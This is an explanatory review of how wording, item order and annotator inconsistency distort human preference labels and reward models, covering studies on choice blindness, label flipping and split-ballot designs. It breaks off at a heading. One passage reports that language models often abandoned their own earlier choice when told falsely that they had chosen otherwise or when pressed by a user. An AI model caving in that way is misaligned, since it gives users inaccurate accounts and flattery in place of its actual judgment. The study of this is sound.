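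The three pairs with supposedly the same request are the best evidence, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

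Changing the wording of the reactor prompt moved the average by 15 points. This is a substantial framing effect only if the two prompts are equivalent, and they may not be. The first is a request for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second is a request for a plan to maximize power output, which might sound to a layperson more like running a power station too hard than like sabotage. Li and colleagues also had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and allowed up to two into the final set, so two prompts on the same topic may differ in harmfulness on purpose.

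The averages for the security prompts are almost identical, so the large individual differences must have mostly cancelled out. A developer who averages ratings from many annotators would lose little from that kind of inconsistency. Some people would presumably differ by 30 points even if they rated an identical prompt twice, an hour and a hundred prompts apart. Nobody measured how many, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from the wording.

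A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues adds little either way. Its 15 participants rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and one of the shifts was statistically significant. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that about 13 per cent of participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. Given the reported spread, the larger shift must have been at least 25 points, which could hardly happen if 13 of the 15 people changed their ratings by less than 15.

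### Whether inconsistent annotators change the verdict

The most widely quotable result in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It uses a different definition of inconsistency, based on themes such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

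A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and annotators' ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent annotators tend to be more lenient.

But an annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves, because each theme contains prompts of very different severity. An annotator who rightly gives a harmless question about privacy a 5 and a request for help with stalking a 95 will have a high variance within that theme.

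The limits of the scale could also produce at least part of the correlation. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts on a serious theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five on a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A stricter annotator agrees about which prompts are worse and would rate each one 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100.

| | Serious theme | Mild theme |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator's ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 |
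| Strict annotator's ratio | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The strict annotator looks far more consistent on the serious theme because four of the five ratings are stuck at 100. Dividing by the person's own overall variance makes the strict annotator look less consistent on the mild theme, so the problem remains and the net result depends on the mix of themes. In a dataset where most themes concern serious harms, strict annotators would tend to appear more consistent.

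The reversals come from a simulation with panels of five annotators, in which a prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of the two (28 of 150).

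Even that figure should be compared with the result of removing a random half of the annotators. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which small panels are unreliable. If 55 per cent of annotators consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will disagree 48 per cent of the time. Any method that splits annotators into a stricter and a more lenient half would also reverse some verdicts, without showing which half was right.

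### Inattention, noise and a direct retest

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate is that annotators were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut prompts sensibly, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This is a good answer to the suggestion that some annotators clicked at random throughout. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed a check, and the rest gave plainly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and plainly benign ones an average of 7. The reply is a weaker answer to occasional lapses. Someone who loses concentration on 5 per cent of prompts will pass all three attention checks 86 per cent of the time and still misjudge seven or eight of the 150 prompts.

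Another objection is that statisticians already have better noise models, which can give each annotator or item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that different kinds of unreliable answer need different treatment. A developer should discard non-attitudes and fix confusing screens, but can still use constructed preferences if the context stays the same. This seems right, and it does not rely on the disputed percentages. They also argue that standard noise models cannot handle errors biased towards leniency, but this argument depends on the correlation with harm ratings. They add that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators by consistency improves a reward model.

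They expect people's preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, and unstable mainly when the judgment is value-laden or ambiguous.

The most direct evidence on pairwise comparisons comes from the small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people favoured the same response 68 per cent of the time overall. If all the pairs were alike and nobody switched to a tie, people who make their usual choice 80 per cent of the time would agree with themselves this often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That is a real preference with a lot of noise. However, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points in either direction. These people were also judging answers to their own questions, so they may have had firmer views than annotators judging answers to a stranger's questions.

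Developers could easily collect better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to estimate the consistency of a whole workforce but not to judge one annotator, because at 68 per cent agreement an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

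### Annotators who justify a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators know what they have just chosen. The method comes from a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

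Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic released. After half of their choices, participants saw one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why. Four times per person, the software instead showed the response they had rejected. In 182 of these 200 trials (91 per cent), the participant wrote a justification without objecting.

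One participant compared answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. They chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus, and were then shown one that said Lucifer was a planet. They praised this second response as specific and accurate.

The 91 per cent figure overstates how much people had forgotten. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown was not the one they had picked, and some may have noticed the swap but assumed it was a glitch. Nine of the people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

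| What the justification described | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response on the screen | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

People's reasons fitted their real choice more often than they fitted the substitute. People often remembered some of what they had liked, even though they did not notice that the text in front of them lacked it.

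The experiment is good evidence that annotators' explanations don't reliably show what decided their choices, so there is a limit to what developers can learn by interviewing them. It also suggests that asking annotators to confirm their answers would catch few errors. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that selected the wrong response in nearly half of all examples and went unnoticed for months. Developers could not rely on annotators to notice a similar bug in annotation software.

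Participants' defense of swapped responses does not show that their original choices were wrong. They made each choice before the software swapped anything, and normal annotation work involves no swaps. In the Lucifer example, the participant first chose the more accurate response and went wrong only when defending the other one. A reward model would have learned from the first choice. Someone can compare two texts competently and forget within seconds which was which, particularly when the next screen shows only one of them without a label.

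The experiment also does not measure stability, because nobody judged the same pair twice; Wu lists a retest as future work. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close. People who barely preferred one response had little reason to object when shown the other.

Wu also tried a version of the swap on 15 language models, most of which had newer replacements by late 2026. When told calmly that they had chosen the other response, nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Unlike the people in the experiment, the models could reread their earlier reasoning. When only the choice remained, without the reasoning, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the user said that the other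 response was much better and asked for a second look, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

If some labels would come out differently on another day, developers need to know how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu tested this by reversing a random share of the 160,800 labels in Anthropic's comparisons and training reward models of two sizes on the result, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu measured each model's accuracy (how often it scored the preferred response higher in unaltered test pairs) and the average gap between the two scores.

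Flipping 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and flipping 32.6 per cent halved it for the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed. The smaller model's dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, by 2.5 with 20 per cent and by 4.5 with 30 per cent. A developer who monitored only accuracy might not notice that anything had happened.

The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. If a share f of labels is flipped at random, a response that would have won a share p of comparisons now wins:

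new share = f + (1 − 2f) × p

If 16.3 per cent of labels are flipped, a response that would have won 60 per cent of its comparisons wins 56.7 per cent, and the score gap shrinks from 0.405 to 0.27. A response that would have won 95 per cent wins 80.3 per cent, and its gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.41. But as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, and with enough data the reward model will still rank the two correctly. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so a smaller gap is not harmful in itself.

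The flips did some harm because the data were limited. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11 per cent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6 per cent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right. The flips did not cause all of these changes, because two models trained on identical labels would also disagree on some pairs. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent flipped. Noisy labels apparently made the model rely more on features that are easy to detect.

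Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The scores that model gave its chosen responses still rose when it had more responses to choose from, but random scores would rise too, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

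These percentages should not be compared directly with the retest. Anthropic's annotators were presumably inconsistent too, so Wu's flips added to noise of that kind already in the original labels. Even if people depart from their usual choice 20 per cent of the time, it does not follow that real preference data have already passed the point where the smaller model's signal halves.

### Close pairs, and what random flips leave out

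In a final simulation, Wu flipped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with either the largest or the smallest score gaps. The table shows how often the smaller model then ranked test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
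| 50%, at random | 44% |

Flipping the labels on the closest pairs did nearly as much damage as replacing all the labels with random ones, and the larger model showed the same pattern. If this is right, a question order or screen layout that changed relatively few labels could do disproportionate harm, because every theory of context effects predicts that context will change the most answers when the pair is close.

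This result calls for caution, however, because simple arithmetic predicts the opposite. Flipping every label on a pair that splits annotators 52 to 48 moves the score gap by only 0.16, while doing the same to a 90–10 pair moves it by 4.4. Wu suggests that close pairs provide much of what a reward model learns. A model does learn little more from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, but flipping that pair's label makes the ranking wrong by the same margin, which should give the pair a large influence on training. Perhaps the pairs that a small model scores as close are often ones where people have clear preferences that the model cannot reliably detect. Until someone repeats the result and explains it, the size of the difference is a weak basis for decisions about annotation.

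The more secure lesson is that the direction of altered labels matters as well as their number. Wu's flips don't favour either response in a pair, whereas a context effect usually favours one. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators would prefer a short response to a long one. If 10 of the 100 labels are flipped at random, the short response still wins by about 54 to 46. If instead the annotators have just read a run of curt, unhelpful answers and 10 of the 55 switch to the long response, the short response loses by 45 to 55.

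Accuracy would be even less useful for detecting such a bias than it was in Wu's simulations. Wu left the test labels unchanged, so the damaged models were tested against undamaged labels. A developer normally tests on labels held out from the same dataset, which come from the same annotators using the same screens. If the context also pushed those labels towards longer responses, the choices of a reward model that had learned to favour length would match them, and its accuracy might not fall at all.

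## What randomized order and split ballots remove, and what they leave

Random label flips shrink the gap between two scores, but flips in the same direction can reverse it. Survey researchers' main defence is to randomize, which turns many one-sided errors into random ones. How well this works for preference data depends on how the context affected the scores.

### Which effects cancel in a comparison

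Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, a shift that makes both responses look better by c points, as a run of poor responses might, drops out of a comparison:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

When an annotator rates a single response, there is no second rating to subtract, so the shift c remains. A developer can correct for it by subtracting each annotator's session average, but this is fair only if sessions contain equally good responses on average, which requires assigning responses to sessions at random. The shift can also affect comparisons if annotators can choose "both are bad".

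Other context effects change how much a quality counts. Suppose annotators score a response by adding up its qualities, each multiplied by a weight:

r = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × caution

If the context raises the weight on caution by δ, the gap between the scores changes by:

δ × (caution of A − caution of B)

This is zero only when the two responses are equally cautious. For example, a user might ask whether it is safe to take two painkillers together. Response A answers directly (helpfulness 3, caution 1), and response B hedges and suggests asking a pharmacist (helpfulness 2, caution 2). The table starts from a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.6 on caution.

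| What the context does | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Makes both responses look better by 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Adds 0.13 to the response in second place, here B | 3.6 | 3.33 | +0.27 | 57% |
| Doubles the weight on caution | 4.2 | 4.4 | −0.2 | 45% |

An annotator who has just read ten requests for help with poisoning someone might well give caution twice as much weight, and A would then lose a comparison it would otherwise win.

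The wording of the question can shift every annotator's answers in the same direction. If annotators see "Which response is more responsible?" when the developer wants to know which is more helpful, the learned gap converges to −0.2 as labels accumulate. With 40 labels, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.8 to +0.4, so the developer can see that the result is uncertain. With 4,000 labels, the interval narrows to −0.26 to −0.14, but the estimate still measures which response annotators find more responsible, not which they find more helpful.

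### Shuffling sides, items and questions

Annotation software can shuffle which side each response appears on, the order of the pairs in a session, and the order of the questions about each pair, and each kind of shuffling has a different effect.

Randomizing which response appears on which side works best, leaving only a slight shrinkage in the measured gap between the two responses. Nobody thinks a response deserves to win more often on the left, so showing it equally often on each side is fair.

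Counterbalancing fixes in advance how many annotators see each order, whereas coin flips leave this to chance. When four annotators judge a pair, coin flips put the same response first for all four one time in eight. For a pair that would split 60 to 40, counterbalancing reduces the sampling variance of the vote share by only 0.4 per cent if the position bonus is 0.13, but by about 20 per cent if it is 1. Coin flips are good enough for most human annotators, but a developer using a small AI judge with a strong position bias should counterbalance.

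Measuring a position effect takes fewer labels with randomized sides than with flip tests. If the software assigns sides at random and records them, any overall lean towards one side is a position effect, and about 1,900 labels on closely matched pairs are enough to detect a bonus of 0.13 four times out of five. Flip tests would take about 1,450 pairs, each labelled twice, for a total of 2,900 labels, if people reverse themselves on 32 per cent of repeats, roughly as they did in the small three-day retest. Flip tests are more useful for showing how often annotators contradict themselves.

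Shuffling the order of the pairs separately for each annotator solves less of the problem. Eckman and colleagues say that it stops any one order from affecting all annotators in the same way but does not eliminate order effects. Suppose the vendor sends everyone the painkiller pair straight after a batch of harmful prompts, and they all double the weight they put on caution. Only 45 per cent choose A, compared with 60 per cent of fresh annotators. If the order is random and a tenth of annotators are in that state when they reach the pair, about 58 per cent choose A.

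After shuffling, every pair in the pool has a small tilt towards caution, where before a few pairs had a large one. These tilts don't average out, because harmful prompts only make people more cautious. In ratings, contrast effects do tend to average out, since a response is about as likely to follow a good neighbour as a poor one. The size of the tilt depends on the share of harmful prompts in the pool, which shuffling doesn't change. Shuffling does remove the link between context and topic, so the reward model doesn't learn to be especially cautious about painkillers.

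Shuffling the order of questions helps least. If half the annotators judge accuracy before overall quality and half judge it afterwards, the overall judgments mix two slightly different ideas of quality. There is no reason to think the mix is better than either one, because the two question orders are not interchangeable, unlike left and right positions for the responses. It is often simpler to ask the question that matters for training first, but this protects only the first pair in a session, because annotators have already answered the accuracy question by the time they reach the second. To measure how the accuracy question affects overall judgments, a developer needs some annotators who never see it.

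### Why active learning gets in the way

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by letting an algorithm pick the next item, usually one that would improve the current model most. Eckman and colleagues call random ordering incompatible with active learning because the algorithm decides the order. They also note that surveys have a similar technique, which has not been widely adopted, partly because survey researchers worry about order effects.

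The the choice of pairs can cause problems as well as their order. The algorithm selects pairs the model is unsure about, which are typically close pairs, and context sways those most easily. If the model is weak on one topic, many of the selected pairs will be about that topic. An early context effect can also change which pairs are selected for the rest of the project. If overcautious labels on the first batch make the model unsure about a different set of pairs, the algorithm will select those next, and nobody will see which pairs it would have selected otherwise.

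The algorithm also changes the mix of items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that annotators looking for something rare, such as fraud or a medical abnormality, miss a larger share of cases than they would if cases were common. An algorithm that puts more or fewer harmful responses in the queue could therefore change the share that annotators catch, even if the responses themselves look the same.

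A workable compromise is to let the algorithm choose a batch of, say, 1,000 pairs, then give them to annotators in different random orders. This randomizes the order within each batch but not between batches. Making a tenth of every batch ordinary pairs chosen at random would give the developer a consistent basis for comparison over time. As of 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research that considered both the model's training needs and the effects of order on annotators, so it is unclear how much of active learning's saving this compromise would preserve.

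Random selection may also require fewer comparisons than the number of possible pairs suggests. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) ranked items from randomly chosen comparisons, scored with chess's Elo system. The number of comparisons needed for a given quality grew in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of items. Going from 100 items to 1,000 multiplies the possible pairs by about 100 but the comparisons needed by only about 15. This helps developers ranking many responses or models. It matters less in the usual case of two responses per prompt, where the number of pairs grows only as fast as the number of prompts.

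### A split ballot for preference data

Shuffling doesn't remove the effects of wording, because every annotator still reads it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared 15 random pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers shuffled the pairs and the order within each pair, but instructions written to change people's beliefs about what the car could do still changed their preferences significantly.

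A developer can measure the effect of question wording with a split ballot, in which two groups judge the same pairs under different wordings. The software should assign one wording to each annotator rather than to each pair, because someone who has just said which of two responses is safer may still be thinking about safety when the next screen asks which is more helpful.

The developer also has to choose a feature of the responses and count how often people pick the response that has it, such as the more cautious one, the longer one, or the one from the newer model. Counting wins for the left-hand response won't help, because with the sides shuffled its share will be close to half under any wording. It is best to name the feature beforehand, since anyone who checks twenty features will probably find a "significant" difference in one of them by chance.

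For a difference of 5 percentage points near an even split, the number of independent labels each group needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Labels from one person are not independent, however. If each annotator gives m labels and the correlation between labels from the same person is ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of:

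1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each annotator gives 50 labels and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and each group needs about 5,400 labels. A correlation of 0.05 means that annotators' personal rates of choosing the cautious response have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which seems plausible for a matter of taste.

| Labels per annotator | Labels needed per group | Annotators needed per group |
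|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 2,280 | 228 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,200 | 86 |

Extra labels from the same people soon stop helping, because the developer would need about 79 annotators per group even with unlimited labels from each. Halving the difference the test must detect quadruples the number of annotators and labels needed, so detecting a wording effect of 2.5 points would take more than 21,000 labels per group at 50 labels per annotator. A large vendor contract could easily include a test of that size, but most academic projects could not afford it.

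The driving-game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues was far smaller, with nine people per group, each making about 49 usable choices. On the same assumptions, it could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more, and the observed shift was 10 points.

One part of their design is still worth copying. When they excluded a participant for inattention or poor comprehension, the replacement judged the same pairs, so every group had the same material and differences between pairs could not be mistaken for an effect of the wording. But if one wording confuses people and more of them fail the comprehension check, those who remain in that group are no longer comparable with the others. A developer should report how many people each group lost, and ideally check whether the result holds with everyone included.

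A split ballot should compare the trained models as well as the votes. In the driving game, the question about better decision-making barely changed how often people's answers agreed with its rule, yet the reward functions learned from that group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's. With so few people this could be luck, but two groups with similar vote shares can still choose differently on the pairs that affect what the model learns.

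### Which wording to keep

Suppose 55 per cent of annotators choose the cautious response when asked which is "more helpful", and 60 per cent when asked which is "better". The split ballot establishes a framing effect of 5 percentage points, but not that either figure is right.

The most satisfying way to choose a wording is by validity, meaning how well its labels capture what the developer wants to measure. This requires evidence from outside the labels. For the painkiller question, pharmacists could judge a few hundred of the responses, and the developer could keep the wording whose labels better match the pharmacists' judgments. For coding help, the evidence might be whether the program ran.

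Researchers can easily pick the wording that makes annotators agree most, but that wording may not measure preferences better. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and argue against treating agreement as evidence of validity. Annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preferences, since people may like different things.

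Repeating items does not solve this either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency test, even if the developer meant "useful to a person in distress".

If no outside evidence exists, a developer can write several versions of the question and assign them at random, which averages over wordings and at least makes the uncertainty visible. Suppose the share choosing the cautious response varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer uses only one wording, the usual 95 per cent interval will contain the average across wordings 64 per cent of the time with 1,000 labels, 25 per cent with 10,000, and 8 per cent with 100,000, because more labels narrow the interval around the answer to that one wording. *Hidden Measurement Error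 in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes the same problem in AI judges, where intervals that ignore the effect of rephrasing a prompt become less trustworthy as the data grow.

Averaging over five wordings would reduce the standard deviation due to wording from 3 points to about 1.3. But averaging makes sense only if the wordings are meant to ask the same thing. Nobody set out to measure the average of "more helpful" and "safer", and if all five wordings share a misleading word, the average will be misleading too.

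The remaining option is to model the wording as a variable. In their statistical survey of training from human feedback, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that when a score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Wording can enter that regression only by changing the weights:

gap under wording q = sum over features of (w + δ_q) × (feature of A − feature of B)

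A term for the wording alone would add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. With the δ terms, the developer can use the labels from every version and see which qualities each wording brings out. But someone still has to choose which wording q the reward model should use when it scores new responses.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several datasets, each based on a different question. In their example of a lottery ticket, people judging outcomes will say that winning is better than losing, while people judging decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Both answers are true, and training a model on both gives it more information than training it on either one alone.

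Where an outside criterion exists, choosing the wording by validity seems clearly best. Averaging suits wordings meant to be synonyms, and modelling suits wordings that measure different things. Developers who do none of these have still chosen a wording, but they don't know how it affected the responses.

### Correcting the labels afterwards

Statistical models can sometimes repair data that somebody has already collected. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover features that should not affect the answer but might, such as the side of the screen or the background design. For worker k:

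P(A preferred to B) = q × logistic(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − q) × logistic(b · x)

Here s is a score, q is the share of the time the worker judges on the merits, x records which of the two items has each irrelevant feature, and b is how strongly the worker reacts to those features. An older model, CrowdBT, gives each worker a single reliability figure. Someone who always clicks on the left gets a figure near one half, so the model gives no weight to any of their answers, including any honest ones.

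Bugakova and colleagues tested their model on 13,856 judgments by 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read. It ranked the passages more accurately than the alternatives. It stayed accurate when the researchers added simulated workers who always picked the first passage, up to one for every real worker. It did less well on a set of search results after they added workers who favoured one side and others who favoured one search engine. CrowdBT looked more stable there, but the researchers did not establish why.

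Under the formula, each answer is based either entirely on merit or entirely on irrelevant features. If a worker clicks on the left response a fifth of the time regardless of content, and otherwise judges on merit, the left one of two equally good responses wins 60 per cent of the time. A position bonus of 0.405 would produce the same figure. But if the left response would win only 5 per cent of the time on merit, the careless worker chooses it 24 per cent of the time, while the bonus raises its share to only about 7 per cent. A developer can therefore look at pairs in which one response is much better to see which account fits the data.

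The larger assumption is that somebody can list the irrelevant features. The side of the screen a response appears on is plainly irrelevant, but length is not, because some users want a longer answer. The model also cannot correct for the wording of the question, because it is the same for both responses.

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, correct instead for the fact that some workers answer far more items than others and so dominate the results. They divide each label's weight by the estimated probability that the worker would have answered that item. A label from someone who answers nine items in ten counts about 1.1 times, and one from someone who answers one in ten counts 10 times.

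This correction helped on two datasets where the busiest workers tended to be the least accurate. With two labels per item, the accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 76.9 to 80.9 per cent on one and from 78.9 to 82.5 per cent on the other. With eight labels, the gains were at most about one point, and accuracy changed little on two datasets without that pattern. In simulations where the busiest workers were the most accurate, the correction made the results worse. Ueda and colleagues concede that a developer usually can't tell in advance which situation applies, because finding out requires the correct answers. The method also assumes that the probabilities follow a fairly simple pattern that an algorithm can recover from who answered what. A developer who uses active learning could record the probability of selecting each item to avoid some of the guesswork. But the weights correct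 only for who judged which items, so any effect of order or wording remains in the labels.

The measurement model of Chew and colleagues is more general. In symbols, annotator i's tendency to give the correct label to item j on occasion t is:

tendency = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ is the true value, and β, ρ and σ are the errors that come from the item, the annotator and the situation. A logistic function turns the tendency into a probability. For subjective tasks, μ_j becomes μ_j + δ_ij, where δ is the annotator's own stable reading of that item. If annotators rate single responses, general harshness ρ affects both members of a pair equally and cancels when someone compares them, but δ remains because it differs from one response to the next. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) adjusts labels for differences between raters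 using a related approach, item response theory, which test designers use to separate a question's difficulty from a student's ability. Because general harshness cancels in comparisons, this adjustment should matter more for ratings.

Chew and colleagues got different results when they defined an error as a label that the annotator later disowned, rather than one that differed from the consensus. Under this definition, the tendency to err varied a great deal between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). They conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in how people read the sentences. This may be right, but with only four annotators, one unusual person could account for much of the variation between them.

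Their estimate of situational noise is more doubtful. The two "trials" behind it are two ways of scoring one label, rather than two separate attempts to label the same item. The second score also considers whether the annotator later thought their own explanation made sense. The estimate, 0.22, is therefore a poor measure of fatigue, distraction or anything else that changed during a session.

Chew and colleagues assume that the parts of their model are separable, but acknowledge that sparse data can confound them. They leave order and task effects to future work and recommend randomizing the order of items. Randomizing matters because if all annotators see the items in the same order, no calculation can separate the effect of that order from β or μ. The effect of a shared wording is likewise part of μ. Statistical correction for these effects requires a design that varies the order and the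 wording. The main analysis also measures truth by consensus among the annotators, so an influence that shifted all of their answers would shift the measure of truth as well.

### What developers would have to record

Most public datasets don't have what these methods need. Ghafouri and colleagues list the requirements as repeated items, equivalent items in different words, and randomized presentation. They chose their two datasets because the more widely used ones lack repeats, varied framings or records of when each judgment was made. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that found many papers do not describe their annotation process at all.

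Wording is the easiest of these to find. Eckman and colleagues praise several teams, including those behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's early comparisons, for publishing detailed instructions, some with screenshots. The cited examples date from 2020 to 2022. Screenshots show what the question looked like at one moment, but not the order in which each annotator saw the pairs or whether the screen changed during data collection.

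The annotation screen can change during a study. *GEB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which people matched images, stories and mathematical statements to abstract structures, added Chinese translations of the labels and definitions after the first four submissions. The paper discloses more than most, reporting both this change and the fact that annotators could see the AI models' predictions throughout. But the researchers did not record which version of the interface each submission used.

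American polling firms that disclose the wording and order of their questions, under a standard their professional association introduced in 2014, have been more accurate than other firms. Disclosure may not be the cause, since careful firms are probably more willing to adopt the standard.

An equivalent record for preference data would be short. For each label, it would include a code for the annotator, the time, the position in the session, which response was on which side, the versions of the question and the screen, and, if an algorithm chose the pair, the probability of choosing it. The software already has nearly all of this when it displays the pair. Publishing detailed timings raises some privacy concerns because they can reveal a lot about how a person works, but a developer could release the order of the items without the times.

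## Cognitive interviews, pretests and rater training

A complete log records which question an annotator saw, but not how they understood it. Survey researchers investigate this before a survey begins by holding cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a draft question and reached their answer. Other tools, such as worked examples and screening tests, are meant to keep annotators accurate once labelling starts, but some of them can also change the opinions that a developer wanted to collect.

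### A cognitive interview, step by step

In a cognitive interview, the interviewer shows someone the draft question and asks them to think aloud while answering. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions, called probes, such as "How did you arrive at your answer?" to bring out what the person left unsaid. The researchers look for misunderstandings and guesses across the interviews, rewrite the question, and interview new people about the new version.

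Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004) trace an early version of the cognitive interview to William Belson in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*. Belson's team carried out 265 of these interviews in London in the 1960s. The interviewers reminded people of a question they had answered the previous day, then asked what they had thought it meant and how they had worked out their answer. They also asked how the person would answer it now and, if the answer had changed, why. Interviewers today usually ask the question and the follow-ups in one session, because people are poor at reconstructing what they thought the day before.

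A short script for "Which response is more helpful?" could use a prompt from someone who asks what their father, just diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, should eat. Response A sets out a week of meals and explains which foods raise blood sugar. Response B acknowledges how unsettling the news must be, suggests two simple changes, and recommends seeing a dietitian together. The table gives the script with invented answers from two annotators.

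| Interviewer's request | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| "Say whatever goes through your mind as you choose." | Counts the facts in each response and picks A | Imagines being the worried relative and picks B |
| "What does 'helpful' mean in this question?" | Telling users things they didn't know | Leaving users calmer and less alone |
| "Suppose B gave no advice about food. Would it still be helpful?" | No | Yes, though a little less |
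| "How easy or difficult was it to choose?" | Easy | Easy |
| "Which response is more useful for planning his meals?" | A | A |

The first annotator reads "helpful" as informative and the second reads it as supportive. Neither found the question difficult, so neither would have complained about it. The last answer shows that the second annotator understood both responses and agrees with the first about which has the better meal advice. From the labels alone, the one-to-one split would look like a difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a developer might personalize the model if people value different things, but should fix the question if people have understood it differently.

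The developer can't determine from the interviews which meaning is right. A developer who wants both qualities could ask two questions, one about information and one about support, and test the questions on people who haven't heard the earlier probes.

A handful of interviews can easily miss an important interpretation. If one annotator in ten understands "helpful" in an unexpected way, ten interviews have a 35 per cent chance of including no such person, and 30 interviews a 4 per cent chance. If the probes expose the unexpected interpretation only half the time, the chance of missing it rises to 60 per cent with ten interviews and 21 per cent with 30.

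### How well interviews predict which questions are bad

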